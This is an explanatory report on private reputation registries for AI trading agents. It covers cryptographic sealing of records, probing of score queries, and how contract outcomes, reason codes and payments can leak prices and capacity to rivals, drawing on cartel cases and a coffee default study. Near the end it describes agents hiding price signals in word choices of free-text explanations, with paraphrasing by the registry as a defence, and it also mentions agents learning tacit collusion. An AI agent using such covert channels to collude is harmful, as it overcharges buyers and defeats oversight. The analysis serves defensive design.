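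In joint computation, several operators calculate an answer from data that none of them can read alone. One method, additive secret sharing, splits each outcome into random numbers called shares. Suppose the operators count from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0. An adjudicator could split a "1" into 20, 35 and 47, which add up to 102, or 1 after starting again. Each of three operators gets one share, and two of them together couldn't tell whether the outcome was 1 or 0. Each operator adds up its shares for Birch's last 100 contracts, and the three totals combined give 97. To reveal only whether the result is at least 95, the operators would have to compare it with 95 without revealing it, which takes further rounds of messages.

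Researchers have applied such ideas to reputation for years. The survey *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) includes a reputation scheme based on additive secret sharing. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) describes a system with two providers. One learns each rating and whom it concerns, while the other learns who gave it. The system calculates the score from encrypted ratings.

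| Method | Who can read the entries | What its users must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | The trustee | The trustee's honesty and security |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The seller and the adjudicators | The adjudicators' signatures and the completeness of the list |
| Secure hardware | The program in the enclave | The hardware maker, the program and the source of its data |
| Joint computation | No single operator | That the operators don't combine their shares |

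Zero-knowledge proofs suit this record well because Birch already knows its own outcomes and needs to hide them only from the reader. Joint computation is more useful for questions about several sellers at once, such as the industry's average rate of late delivery, where no single seller has all the data. It can also be fragile. In the three-operator example, one operator going offline could stop the whole system.

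### What exists for agents in 2026

Trustees and clean teams are ordinary business arrangements that a registry for agents could use straight away. The cryptographic versions are less mature.

Instead of sealing records, Ethereum's ERC-8004 describes all its reputation signals as a public good. Its Validation Registry could accept results from zero-knowledge proofs or enclaves, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry. ERC-8126, Ethereum's standard for verifying agents, uses zero-knowledge proofs when checking an agent's security. It gives the agent a risk score from 0 to 100, which doesn't measure whether the agent keeps its contracts.

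Gopalakrishna's system is a working prototype for proving facts about private data, such as the size of an order. Neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent has a standard place in its messages for a proof, so Gopalakrishna proposes one and shows that it works with both. Shih and colleagues have published code for zk-promises, *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025), but warn that it is only for performance tests and is full of security vulnerabilities. Reid and colleagues say a shared agent market could provide controls such as reputation records and selective disclosure, in which an agent proves one fact without showing the data behind it. A private, complete record of whether AI agents keep their contracts would combine these pieces, but it is still a proposal.

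### Finding a score in seven questions

A yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a reader who can ask many questions can find the exact score. There are 101 possible scores from 0 to 100, and each well-chosen question rules out about half of those that remain. Six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 scores, while seven can distinguish 2⁷ = 128, so seven questions are always enough. If Alder's agent posed as a buyer, it could find Birch's score of 97 like this:

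| Question | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50? | Yes | 50–100 |
| At least 75? | Yes | 75–100 |
| At least 88? | Yes | 88–100 |
| At least 94? | Yes | 94–100 |
| At least 97? | Yes | 97–100 |
| At least 99? | No | 97–98 |
| At least 98? | No | 97 |

Alder could then ask "at least 97?" every day and usually learn of a new breach within a day. If it could also choose how many contracts the question covered, it wouldn't need the score, because asking "Did Birch honor at least 1 of its last 1 contracts?" would reveal the latest outcome.

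The registry could allow only a few fixed questions. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs every permitted question, and the program that checks the proofs rejects any others. This is meant to stop a compromised agent from setting itself an easy test, but it would also limit probing. If the only permitted thresholds were 80, 90 and 95 out of the last 100, Alder could learn only that Birch's score was 95 or higher. Shih and colleagues instead let the website choose the threshold each time.

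However, fixed thresholds weaken deterrence. At 97, Birch could break two more contracts before any buyer got a different answer, so it might lose no trade by diverting Dunmore's valves. Buyers also couldn't tell a score of 94 from one of 90. More thresholds would reduce both problems but let rivals learn the score more precisely.

A limit of one question per buyer would still let buyers choose the threshold, but Alder could get around it with seven shell buyers. To prevent this, the registry would have to check who owned each buyer or require evidence that the buyer was negotiating a real order. A fee of €50 per question would make daily checks cost €18,250 a year, which a profitable cartel could afford. The same fee would equal half the value of an honest buyer's €100 order.

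Sellers could also protect themselves by refusing to answer. With zero-knowledge proofs, Birch has to create each answer, so it would notice if a supposed buyer asked seven questions without placing an order. But a seller with a bad score would refuse too, so buyers would be suspicious of every refusal.

The registry could log questions to detect probing, but the log itself would be sensitive. Gopalakrishna notes that zero-knowledge proofs don't hide who asks which question or how often, and that a burst of questions can reveal trading activity. If several builders suddenly asked about Birch, anyone who could see the log would know that Birch was competing for their orders. The registry could add dummy questions or process questions in batches, but this would increase traffic and slow down answers.

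Even with these limits, a buyer might pass its answer on to Birch's rivals. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses proofs tied to one reader's cryptographic key, so nobody else can verify them. Fenwick could still tell Alder what it had learned, but couldn't prove it. This helps against a buyer that sells its answers to strangers, but not against a shell buyer that Alder controls.

### The trustee as a channel for collusion

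AC-Treuhand also received confidential data from competitors and used its position to help run a cartel. A trustee for the valve market could do the same, because it would know who charged what and who had broken a promise.

The law deters a trustee from helping a cartel to some extent, because the trustee could be liable, as AC-Treuhand was. Under the European Commission guidelines, a firm that supplied data is not at fault if the trustee passed the data on without telling the firm, or if the firm couldn't reasonably have foreseen that the trustee would do so. A pricing tool that combines sensitive data from several competitors could also amount to collusion under the guidelines, even if a single IT company runs it, so the trustee should not use its data to advise sellers on prices.

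Liability matters only if someone discovers the leak. Changing whom the trustee works for may help more. The peroxide producers chose and paid AC-Treuhand. A trustee that buyers chose and paid would have less to gain from helping sellers overcharge them.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce what a trustee could leak, but they make it easier for a seller to disclose its own record. Because Birch holds v and r for each entry, it can prove its whole record to anyone, including Alder. Cartel members could require these proofs from one another every month. A trustee could prevent this by letting Birch view and correct its entries without giving it signed copies. Birch could still tell its rivals what the record contained, but it couldn't prove it.

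### Investigators and sealed logs

An official investigating a suspected cartel can read a public log without alerting the firms. If a trustee holds a sealed log, the official needs legal authority to demand the data, though the trustee could still comply without telling the firms.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the official might have to ask the suspects themselves for the outcomes. No amount of computing power can recover the outcomes from the commitments without the random numbers. If Birch deleted its copies, and the adjudicators hadn't kept theirs, that evidence would be gone. But Birch couldn't hand over an altered record, because the figures would no longer match the registry's published fingerprint.

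Shih and colleagues accept that a subpoena could expose a user's recent actions, because the user has to keep a list of open tickets. Once tickets expire, their system no longer holds anything that identifies those actions. This protects people who post anonymously, but an expiry time of 24 hours would be too short for a market where a cartel may last for decades. A contract registry would need adjudicators to keep copies for a fixed number of years. It could also encrypt a backup and split the key between the trustee and a court so that neither could open it alone, but any such backup would create a target for theft.

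Sealing the record may even help investigators if it lets the registry collect more. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring all agents in a shared market for synchronized price changes, bids that reinforce one another and matching changes in supply. Agents can learn to keep prices high by watching one another, without exchanging messages. A performance-only record contains no prices, so it couldn't be used to find these patterns even if it were public. A trustee with the full contracts could look for them and report suspicious cases to the authority. Reid and colleagues think market rules must require firms to share this data, since firms that profit from collusion won't volunteer it.

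### New sellers

A new valve maker that completes two contracts a month needs more than four years before it can prove that it honored 95 of its last 100. Chishti and colleagues list this cold-start problem among the open challenges for agent reputation. The registry could add a shorter test, such as 19 of the last 20, which the newcomer could take after ten months. But a seller that keeps only 85% of its contracts has about an 18% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 0.2% for the longer one, if each outcome is independent.

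Buyers could limit their risk by starting with small orders. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with little trust should face closer supervision and caps on the value of their transactions, and gain more freedom as their record improves. This lets newcomers start trading but keeps them out of the largest contracts for a while.

The existing sellers could do more direct harm if they controlled the registry. They could refuse to list a new competitor, charge it a high fee or delay its entries, and buyers might take a missing record as a bad sign. An independent operator with published admission rules would reduce this risk. Competition law also limits how far firms may shut rivals out of a shared database.

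Restricted access has an advantage over a public log for a newcomer that does get in, because existing sellers couldn't use the entries to find and target the newcomer's customers.

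## Whether kept and broken contracts reveal prices and capacities

Restricting access to a record costs money and makes buyers depend on a trustee or on cryptography. It is worth doing only if rivals could learn something important just from knowing which contracts were kept or broken. Sellers often break contracts because the market price has risen or because their plant is full, so a rival that knows when a breach happened can sometimes infer the contract price or the size of the plant.

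### Three outcomes and a published price

Suppose a trader sells a metal whose market price appears in the newspapers every day. In December it agrees to make three monthly deliveries to one buyer at a fixed price of p euros per unit. If it breaks a promise, it can sell the metal to someone else at the market price, s, but must pay a fixed penalty, d. Breach brings in s − d and delivery brings in p, so the trader breaks the contract when

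s > p + d.

A rival trader doesn't know p. It does know that the penalty is €5, and it can read the outcomes in the record.

| Delivery | Market price | Outcome | What the rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | €104 | Honored | p is at least €99 |
| February | €108 | Honored | p is at least €103 |
| March | €112 | Breached | p is below €107 |

The contract price is therefore between €103 and €107. Suppose the rival had planned to offer this buyer €98 for the next contract. It can now ask €102 and still be sure of undercutting the current seller, so the buyer pays €4 more per unit although nobody published a price.

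Honored contracts put a lower limit on p, and breaches put an upper limit on it. The range becomes narrow only if the market price is slightly below p + d at some times and slightly above it at others. If the market price had stayed at €104 all winter, the rival would have learned only that p was at least €99.

The rival also needs to know d. Without it, the same three outcomes show only that p + d lies between €108 and €112. If d could be anything from zero to €20, the price could be anything from €88 to €112. A penalty clause may be standard in the trade, but d also includes the future business a seller loses by breaking its word. In the earlier example, Alder and Cedar can't observe Birch's discount factor. If it is 0.9, Birch stands to lose €45,000 of future trade, or €9 on each of Dunmore's 5,000 valves, and would divert them only for an offer above €51 each. If it is 0.8, Birch would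 divert them for any offer above €46.

A record that deters breaches well also hides prices better. If the loss from a recorded breach, d, is large, sellers rarely break contracts for profit, so the record contains few upper limits on contract prices. The lower limits are also weaker. If d is €40, a delivery when the market price is €108 shows only that the contract price was at least €68.

Some contracts require the seller to pay the buyer's actual loss, s − p, instead of a fixed penalty. A seller that breaks such a contract receives s, pays s − p and is left with p, which is what it would have earned by delivering. It gains nothing from breach at any market price, so its breaches reveal nothing about p. The cotton tribunals' usual award works in this way. If compensation covers only a share c of the buyer's loss, and the seller also loses future trade worth L per unit, breach pays when

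s − p > L/(1−c).

If L is €5, the market price has to rise €5 above the contract price when there is no compensation, €10 when compensation covers half the loss, and €25 when it covers 80%.

Accidental breaches make the conclusions less certain. Suppose that after the February delivery, the rival considers every price between €103 and €113 equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that p is below €107. If the trader always breaks the contract when it pays to, and otherwise fails by accident 5% of the time, the March breach raises that chance to 93%. But real sellers may follow this rule much less closely.

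### What coffee mills do when the price rises

Blouin and Macchiavello, in *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, measured how often sellers break contracts because the market has moved. They used a lender's confidential files on 967 loans to 272 coffee mills in 24 countries. Before the harvest, a mill agrees to sell coffee to a foreign buyer. The lender advances the mill money against that contract to buy coffee cherries from farmers. When the coffee arrives, the buyer repays the lender directly. About 45% of the contracts had a fixed price. In the rest, the price was the market price plus or minus an agreed amount.

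For each contract, Blouin and Macchiavello divided the market price at delivery by the futures market's prediction of that price at the time of signing. A ratio above 1 means coffee had become unexpectedly expensive, which would tempt a mill with a fixed price, but not one with an indexed price, to sell to someone else. An unexpected price rise of 10% increased defaults on fixed-price contracts by about three percentage points and had no detectable effect on indexed ones.

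Higher coffee prices might instead have forced mills to default by raising what they had to pay farmers. To rule this out, the two economists looked at deliveries due after the harvest, when the mills had already paid for their cherries. They compared deliveries due just before and just after the market rose by at least 3% in a week. The default rate on fixed-price contracts was about 12 percentage points higher in the week after the rise than in the week before. Indexed contracts again showed no increase. The samples are small, with 70 contracts in the one-week comparison.

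Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that between 42% and 59% of the defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic. They got the upper figure by comparing the default rate after an unexpected price rise (14.5%) with the rate when there was none (6.8%). The 7.7-point difference is 59% of the overall default rate of 13%. The lower figure comes from the comparison of deliveries around price jumps. They also found almost all of the mills that had defaulted still in business years later, which suggests that most could have survived without defaulting.

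The lender's files didn't show whether the coffee had arrived, so the study inferred a breach when a loan was unpaid or at least 90 days late. In another 12% of scheduled deliveries, the mill or a different buyer repaid the loan on time, which may also mean that the mill had sold the coffee elsewhere. Including all such signs changes the estimated range to 36% to 57%. The effect also depends heavily on large price movements, since the main estimate is not statistically significant without the quarter of observations with the biggest price surprises.

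Even if half of all defaults are strategic, a single default reveals much less about the price than the metal example suggests. Suppose the metal trader defaulted as often as a coffee mill, 14.5% of the time when breach was profitable and 6.8% when it wasn't. The March breach would then raise the chance that p was below €107 from 40% to only 59%, instead of 93%. An honored contract would reveal almost nothing, because mills usually deliver in both situations.

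Most mills deliver even when they could sell for more elsewhere, because they have a lot to lose by defaulting. Blouin and Macchiavello estimate that the median mill's relationship with its buyer and lender was worth 44% of the contract's value. If that were all a mill had at stake, it would keep delivering until the market price was 44% above the contract price. Their full model also counts the loan, which a defaulting mill might keep. For the middle half of mills, the relationship was worth between 34% and 133% of the contract's value. Considering only the relationship, a rival that saw a default at a market price of $200 could conclude that the contract price was below $149 if the mill was at the bottom of this range, but below $86 if it was at the top.

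A default reveals more about the kind of contract. In the two weeks after a price jump, about 20% of fixed-price deliveries ended in default, compared with 6% of indexed ones. A rival that initially assumed a 45% chance of a fixed price would raise that estimate to 73% after seeing a default. It would then have good reason to think that the mill had been committed to an old price, though it would not know what that price was.

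Renegotiation can also mislead a rival. One coffee buyer told Blouin and Macchiavello that when prices rose and a mill asked for more money, the buyer usually agreed, because enforcing the contract was almost impossible. Such a contract would be recorded as "honored", and any lower limit a rival calculated would apply to the new price.

A falling market tempts buyers to abandon expensive contracts, so in principle rivals could use buyers' breaches in the same way. The coffee study found no sign that buyers abandoned contracts for this reason. Foreign buyers hedge their purchases on the futures market, so refusing a delivery could leave them unable to meet their other obligations.

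The lender seems to have used dates and market prices to judge the mills. After a default on a fixed-price contract, it was less likely to lend again if the market price had risen beforehand. A buyer of metal could likewise check a performance record to see whether a seller's breaches coincided with high prices. The due date helps a buyer recognize a deliberate breach for the same reason it helps a rival estimate the price.

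### When a plant is full

A rival can estimate capacity without any market data. Suppose Birch receives 40 equal orders in April and delivers all of them on time. In May it accepts 50 and delivers 40. From April alone, a rival learns only that Birch can fill at least 40 orders a month, but the ten failures in May suggest that it can't fill many more. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each order had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, ten or more out of 50 would fail in only about one month in 6,000.

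Once Alder knows the limit, it can use the number of entries to estimate how busy Birch is. If Birch completes 25 orders in August, it probably has room for 15 more and may cut its price to fill them. If Birch completes 40, Alder can raise its own price with little risk of losing business to Birch. A price calculated from old contracts may soon be out of date, but a plant's capacity often stays the same for years.

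The method works even without breaches. A careful seller that turns away orders it can't fill would have a perfect record, but if it completed exactly 40 contracts in every month of a busy spring, rivals could guess that 40 a month was the most it could handle.

Several things can make the estimate wrong. The orders have to be of similar size, because a plant that delivers 40 large batches one month may deliver 200 small ones the next. A strike or a steel shortage could also explain the failures in May, so Alder would need a second busy month to confirm that capacity was the cause, unless a reason code recorded it. Late orders also distort the following month. If Birch starts June by finishing the ten orders left over from May, it will have room for only 30 of its 40 new ones. Alder might then think Birch's capacity had fallen to 30 orders a month when it was still 40.

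Which orders Birch delays may reveal something about its prices. If it has to delay ten orders, it will lose least by choosing those with the lowest p + d, meaning a low price, a weak penalty clause or little future business. A rival that repeatedly saw Dunmore's orders delayed could guess that Dunmore was paying a low price for its valves.

### Results of past auctions

In *Sony Optiarc, Inc. and Sony Optiarc America, Inc. v European Commission* (2019), a cartel case about optical disk drives, the General Court of the European Union had to consider how useful final bidding results are to competitors. Dell and Hewlett Packard bought drives every quarter from a small group of approved suppliers. According to the judgment, the best bid typically won 35 to 45% of the volume, the second best 25 to 30% and the third 20%. If a computer maker needed a million drives, a supplier that knew a rival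 had come second would also know that the rival had sold 250,000 to 300,000 of them, without seeing its bid.

The European Commission found that the suppliers coordinated their bids from June 2004 to November 2008, mostly in phone calls between two firms. They exchanged prices, capacity and stock levels, and monitored each supplier's rank, price and volume after an auction or negotiation closed. According to Agence Europe's *Commission decision partially annulled but fines upheld*, the fines totalled €116 million. The Court of Justice later annulled part of the decision but left the fines unchanged.

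The General Court's remark about past auction results, mentioned earlier in connection with monitoring, comes from the parallel case brought by Sony's parent company. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that the court also considered the results highly relevant "with a view to future contracts" in the circumstances of that case. There, the same few suppliers would be competing for the same customers again three months later, so a result from the last quarter could still help a supplier decide what to bid in the next one.

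A performance record contains less information than these suppliers had. It leaves out bids and ranks, and on-time delivery doesn't show whether the seller charged a low price. But if the record names both parties, it shows who won the customer, and the number of completed contracts gives rivals a rough idea of volume. The Sony case therefore weakens the argument that outcomes are harmless because they are in the past, especially where a few sellers regularly compete for the same buyers. The case doesn't show that outcomes without names, prices or volumes would have been useful to the cartel.

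### Promises about the price itself

For some commitments, the outcome reveals information about the price. Suppose Birch promises Dunmore that its valves will cost no more than €45 this year. Anyone who knows about this cap and sees the entry "honored" learns that Dunmore paid €45 or less. If Birch had also broken an earlier promise to stay below €40 that year, they could tell that the price was between €40 and €45.

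A most-favored-customer clause promises a buyer that no other customer will pay less. Suppose Birch sells to Dunmore at €42 with such a clause. An "honored" entry then shows that every other customer paid at least €42. A "breached" entry shows that somebody got a discount, which cartel members have trouble detecting through ordinary monitoring. Even a reader who doesn't know Dunmore's price learns whether Birch charged another customer less.

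The record can also reveal capacity. If Birch promises to keep 2,000 valves a month available for Dunmore, anyone who knows the clause can infer from an "honored" entry that Birch had at least that much capacity.

Leaving the contract's terms out of the record hides these facts from strangers, but less reliably from rivals, who may know the clause from their own dealings. If Dunmore requires the same clause from all its suppliers, Alder would have signed one too. Alder could also recognize the entry by its date if buyers usually check such clauses at the end of the year.

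The registry could record only promises about delivery and payment, leaving out those about prices or capacity. Most buyers would lose little, because they mainly want to know whether the goods will arrive. However, the registry would no longer warn them about a seller that delivers on time but cheats on discounts. Alternatively, the registry could publish one entry for the whole contract and mark it "breached" if the seller broke any promise in it. Readers would then know that the seller had broken a promise, but not whether it concerned the price. An "honored" entry would still confirm that the seller kept every promise, so a rival that knew about a price or capacity clause in the contract would learn as much as before.

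### Matching payments to agents

If an agent is paid on a public blockchain, a rival may be able to see the price without having to infer it. ERC-8004 reserves a field for the wallet where an agent wants to be paid. At first this is the owner's wallet. The owner can change it only by proving control of the new one, and the registry clears the field when the agent gets a new owner. These rules help customers pay the right party. They also let Xiong and colleagues attribute x402 payments to particular agents, though the researchers warn that the payments can take complicated routes.

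A performance record can help an observer match a payment to a contract. Suppose Birch's wallet received €210,000, €48,000 and €9,500 on 12 March. Those amounts alone don't identify the customers. But if the record shows that Birch delivered to Dunmore that day, and Alder knows that Dunmore places the largest orders, Alder can match Dunmore to the €210,000. If Alder also knows the quantity, it can work out the unit price. If a feedback file included the payment's transaction reference, Alder wouldn't have to guess which payment was Dunmore's.

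The match is harder when an agent receives thousands of similar payments, but then the price may already be obvious. If a translation agent's wallet keeps receiving two-cent payments, everyone can see what it charges per request.

Birch could use a new wallet for each contract, but if it later moved the money into one account, an observer could link the wallets. Paying by bank transfer, or through a service that combines many customers' payments, would hide the amounts better.

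### Coarser dates and longer delays

In the metal example, the rival could calculate the price because it knew the market price on each due date. If the record gave only the month, the rival would have to consider every price the market reached that month.

| Month | Range of market prices | Outcome | What the rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | €98–106 | Honored | p is at least €93 |
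| February | €101–110 | Honored | p is at least €96 |
| March | €105–114 | Breached | p is below €109 |

The range grows from €4 wide to €13 wide, and giving only the quarter would widen it further. But buyers would find it harder to tell whether a seller tended to default when prices were high. Monthly dates also wouldn't hide that Birch filled 40 orders in May.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly the information goes out of date. The European Commission suggests that information can count as historical once it is several times older than the typical contract or pricing cycle in the industry. For metal sold on one-year contracts, this would mean waiting several years, by which time the record would be nearly useless to buyers. For computing time that is repriced every hour, a few days might be enough. A three-day delay would barely weaken deterrence, since it would take only about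 €500 off the €45,000 of trade that Birch stood to lose. Delay protects capacities less well than prices, because a plant or data centre may be the same size next year.

### Totals instead of single entries

The registry could publish only the percentage of contracts that each seller had honored. Readers then couldn't match outcomes to the market prices on particular days, so they couldn't do the calculation in the metal example. They also couldn't work out the number of orders, because "80% honored" could mean 40 out of 50 or 8 out of 10.

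If the registry recalculated the percentage after every contract, a rival who saw it fall on 3 March could infer that the agent had just broken a contract. The registry would prevent this by publishing the percentage once a quarter, with at least 20 new contracts in each update. A zero-knowledge proof that the percentage is above a threshold would reveal even less.

A quarterly percentage could still hint at a seller's capacity. If Birch's percentage fell from 100% to 80% in a busy spring and recovered in the summer, rivals would suspect that Birch had accepted too many orders. Combining the sellers' figures would hide this, but buyers could no longer use the result to choose a seller.

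### Hiding the customer

In the metal example, the rival could combine the February and March entries because it knew that both deliveries had the same price. If the record hid the buyers and the two entries came from different contracts, the rival would know only that one contract had a price of at least €103 and another had a price below €107. Those prices could be €150 and €60.

Hiding the customers therefore protects prices well when each customer negotiates its own price. It protects them much less if the seller charges everyone the same, since all the entries then describe one price. A rival may also recognize a customer from the dates, for instance if only one takes delivery on the first Monday of every month. Capacity remains visible, because Alder can count Birch's orders without knowing who placed them.

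### Adding random errors

The registry could also change some entries at random before publishing them. Statisticians use this method, known as randomized response, to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. If the registry flips each outcome with a probability of 1/4, changing "honored" to "breached" or the reverse, nobody can be sure whether a particular "breached" entry is true.

Readers can still estimate a seller's overall record, because they know how often the registry flips entries. If the true breach rate is r, the published rate will on average be

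¾r + ¼(1−r) = ¼ + r/2.

A seller that never breaks a contract appears to breach 25% of the time, and one that breaks 5% of its contracts appears to breach 27.5% of the time. This difference is small compared with the random variation. The published rate over n entries has a standard error of about 0.433/√n, so it takes about 1,200 entries for the 2.5-point difference to equal two standard errors.

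Even with 1,200 entries, a buyer that set its cutoff halfway between 25% and 27.5% would misjudge either kind of seller about one time in six. With accurate entries, a buyer could do as well with 36, because a seller that breaks 5% of its contracts has about a one in six chance of completing 36 without a breach. At ten contracts a month, 36 entries take less than four months and 1,200 take ten years.

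Flipping fewer entries helps buyers but makes each entry more informative. The middle column below assumes the reader initially thought a breach and a delivery equally likely.

| Chance of flipping an entry | Chance that a "breached" entry is true | Entries needed to separate 0% from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | about 94 |
| 10% | 90% | about 225 |
| 25% | 75% | about 1,200 |
| 40% | 60% | about 9,600 |

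Even flipping a quarter of the entries may not hide a full plant. In May, when Birch filled 40 of 50 orders, the record would show about 17 or 18 breaches on average, compared with 12 or 13 if it had filled them all. That number varies randomly by about three, so a rival would be suspicious but not certain. The rival could also still count the 50 entries.

The registry must decide at random only once whether to flip each entry, and keep the result. If it made a new random choice for every request, Alder could ask for the same entry 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

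The false entries would make even a perfect seller appear to have committed many breaches, so buyers would have to ignore individual breaches in a small record. A seller could then break one large contract without much harm to its reputation. Random errors also do not fully resolve the competition concern, because, as the European Commission points out, even incorrect or misleading information can influence how competitors behave.

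### Valves and computing time

Outcomes reveal little about valve prices. No exchange publishes a daily price for hydraulic valves, and each builder negotiates its own contract. A rival can't see what Birch would lose through a breach, and many late deliveries have nothing to do with the price. Birch has only about 13 regular customers, so its rivals have few outcomes to study. Birch's capacity is more exposed, especially if the orders are of similar size and the record shows precise dates. Publishing only the percentage of contracts kept each quarter would remove most of that information and still warn buyers about a seller that is often late.

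Computing time could be at the other extreme. Suppose a provider's agent agrees to supply one customer with an hour of processor time every hour for a month, at a fixed price. A public exchange lists the current market price, which varies evenly between €2 and €3 over the month. The contract uses public code that sets the refund for a missed hour at €0.20, and the provider automatically sells the hour elsewhere whenever that earns more. The month has 720 hours, so the record shows whether the agent kept its promise at market prices about a seventh of a cent apart. If the agent breaks its promise whenever the market price is above €2.60 and keeps it otherwise, the contract price is almost exactly €2.40, which is €2.60 minus the €0.20 refund. With so many entries, occasional technical failures would hardly affect the result.

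Rivals could also learn the provider's capacity from these entries if it sold identical hours to many customers and failed to deliver some whenever demand passed a certain level. Hiding the customers wouldn't prevent this, and it wouldn't protect the price either if every customer paid the same. Rivals couldn't infer the price if it were indexed, or if the refund were so large that the provider never gained by selling the hour elsewhere, but neither change would hide how many customers the provider could serve at once.

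## Whether the reasons for a failure can be recorded safely

A rival that reads "breached" can't tell whether the seller took a better offer or had a fire at its plant, which helps hide the seller's prices. But buyers can't tell either. In the coffee study, roughly half of the defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic, so a buyer that dropped every defaulting mill would have punished about one unlucky mill for every mill that chose to default. A reason code, a standard label for why a seller failed, would let buyers distinguish unlucky sellers from those that chose to default. It might also show Alder that Birch has no stock left or that its costs have risen.

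### Refusals with a good reason

Sometimes a seller fails because its partner failed first. Suppose Birch has agreed to deliver valves to Dunmore in two batches. Dunmore doesn't pay for the first, so Birch withholds the second. If the record marks Birch's delivery "breached", Birch looks just like a seller that diverted the goods.

Game theorists encounter this problem in models of cooperation among strangers. In one example, a large group of honest traders meet in new pairs every round. Each has a public mark, good or bad, from its latest round, and serves a partner only if the partner's mark is good. Accidents stop a willing trader from serving its partner 1% of the time.

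Under a plain score, a trader that doesn't serve its partner gets a bad mark, whatever the cause, so a trader that turns away a partner with a bad mark gets one too. A trader can finish the round with a good mark only if its partner started with one and no accident happened, so the share of good marks shrinks by 1% every round. After 69 rounds, half the traders have bad marks, though none has cheated.

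Under a rule called standing, a refusal counts against a trader only if the partner was in good standing. Traders can then refuse partners with bad marks without hurting their own records, and the share of bad marks stays at about 1%. But whoever updates the marks must know whom each trader refused, and a plain score doesn't record that. The law merchant's judge similarly awarded damages only to a complainant who had dealt honestly.

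A contract registry is less exposed than these traders, because a firm that declines to deal with a stranger signs nothing and gets no entry. The problem arises in contracts already under way, and can spread along a supply chain. If a furnace breaks at a steel mill and the mill delivers late to Birch, Birch may deliver late to Dunmore, and Dunmore to a tractor dealer. The registry would then have three "breached" entries caused by the same broken furnace.

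### How many false excuses a record can tolerate

Recognizing honest accidents can strengthen deterrence. If buyers treat accidents as cheating, a 5% monthly risk of an accident does as much harm as the false breach entries described earlier, so Birch diverts Dunmore's valves. If the adjudicator excuses every accident and buyers ignore excused breaches, Birch again has €45,000 of future trade at stake, more than the €30,000 it could gain by diverting the valves, so it delivers them.

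However, Birch could also divert the valves and blame a machine. If a share q of false excuses succeeds, its expected loss from cheating is €45,000 × (1−q), which covers the €30,000 gain only if q is at most one third. The limit is lower if the adjudicator also rejects some real accidents. If it recognizes only four out of five, Birch's stake is about €41,000, and the adjudicator can accept no more than about 27% of false excuses.

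### What five codes reveal

| Reason code | What a buyer learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plant outage | The seller may not have had a choice | The seller has less capacity, perhaps for weeks |
| No stock | The seller promised more than it had | The seller can't fill urgent orders |
| Input cost rise | The seller may break a contract that becomes unprofitable | The contract price is low compared with current costs |
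| Better offer | The seller broke its word for money | Another customer is paying more |
| Buyer's breach | The seller isn't to blame | The buyer may be short of cash, and the seller may have unsold goods |

The plant outage code is the most useful to an honest seller but also one of the most revealing. It directly shows what Alder would otherwise have to infer by counting Birch's entries. "No stock" reveals a briefer shortage, since Birch can make more valves.

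A code that gives a financial reason for a breach removes the doubt that protected prices in the metal example. If the March breach were recorded with the code "better offer", readers would know that the contract price was below €107. Without the code, they could not rule out an accident.

A code for a rise in input costs allows a similar calculation. Suppose every valve maker knows that a valve now costs about €50 to make, and that a breach costs Birch €5 per valve in penalties and lost trade. Birch gains from a breach only if it would lose more than €5 per valve by delivering, so the other valve makers can infer from the code that its contract price was below about €45.

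"Buyer's breach" reveals more about Dunmore than about Birch. Other suppliers might demand cash in advance from Dunmore. That would be sensible if Dunmore couldn't pay, but harmful if it had withheld payment because the valves were faulty.

Few sellers would admit that they broke a contract to take a better offer. If sellers chose their own reason codes, they would record most strategic defaults as outages or shortages, and buyers and rivals would learn to distrust those codes. The codes would not help buyers much unless an adjudicator assigned them, but accurate codes would also help rivals.

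The European Commission's guidelines warn that exchanging information, even if it is already easy to obtain, may restrict competition if firms attach comments that could signal what they want their competitors to do. This applies directly to reasons for a failure. Everyone in the valve trade might already know about a missed deadline, but adding "nobody can deliver at these prices" would invite Alder and Cedar to raise theirs.

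The other warning is that firms at a trade meeting may mention rising supply costs that everyone already knows about, but must not publicly evaluate how they will each respond. The Commission applies the same reasoning when a firm comments on market events in its own announcements. "Input cost rise" is borderline because the cause is public, but the entry also reveals that Birch responded by refusing to deliver at the old price. After several such entries, Alder could expect Birch to pass the next increase on to its customers.

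### Explanations that a language model writes

A free-text explanation can reveal capacity, costs and strategy together. The language model that drafts it for Birch's agent may be working from the order book, supplier emails and internal price list. If Dunmore asks for an explanation, the model might write, "Line 2 is down until mid-April and steel has risen 12%, so we are putting orders above €45 first." This would help Dunmore, but if it were in a public log, Alder could also learn which orders Birch is neglecting and for how long, without anyone at Birch having intended to disclose this.

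Agents can also use free text to send hidden messages. Two agents could agree in advance what it means to write "late" rather than "delayed", or "because" rather than "since", and other readers would see a normal apology. Fourteen such choices distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 messages, enough to encode any price from €0.01 to €100.00. A code from a list of five can distinguish only five messages.

The registry could have its own model rewrite every explanation. That would destroy most messages hidden in the wording, but the new text would still contain the facts about line 2 and the price of steel. If the model removed those facts too, the explanation would be little more than a reason code. Birch could instead give Dunmore the full explanation privately, since Dunmore needs it to plan its own production.

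A cartel could agree on a secret meaning for a code too, for instance that "input cost rise" means "raise prices on Monday". The signal would be clumsy, because Birch would have to break a contract to send it, and unreliable if an adjudicator chose the code.

### Published outages in the electricity market

EU law already requires wholesale electricity firms to publish their failures. The consolidated text of REMIT on EUR-Lex, which prohibits insider trading and market manipulation in energy markets, defines inside information as precise, unpublished information that would be likely to affect wholesale prices significantly. This can include information about the capacity and use of power plants. *What is the obligation to disclose inside information?*, guidance from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, confirms that firms must publicly disclose such information, including planned and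 unplanned outages, in good time.

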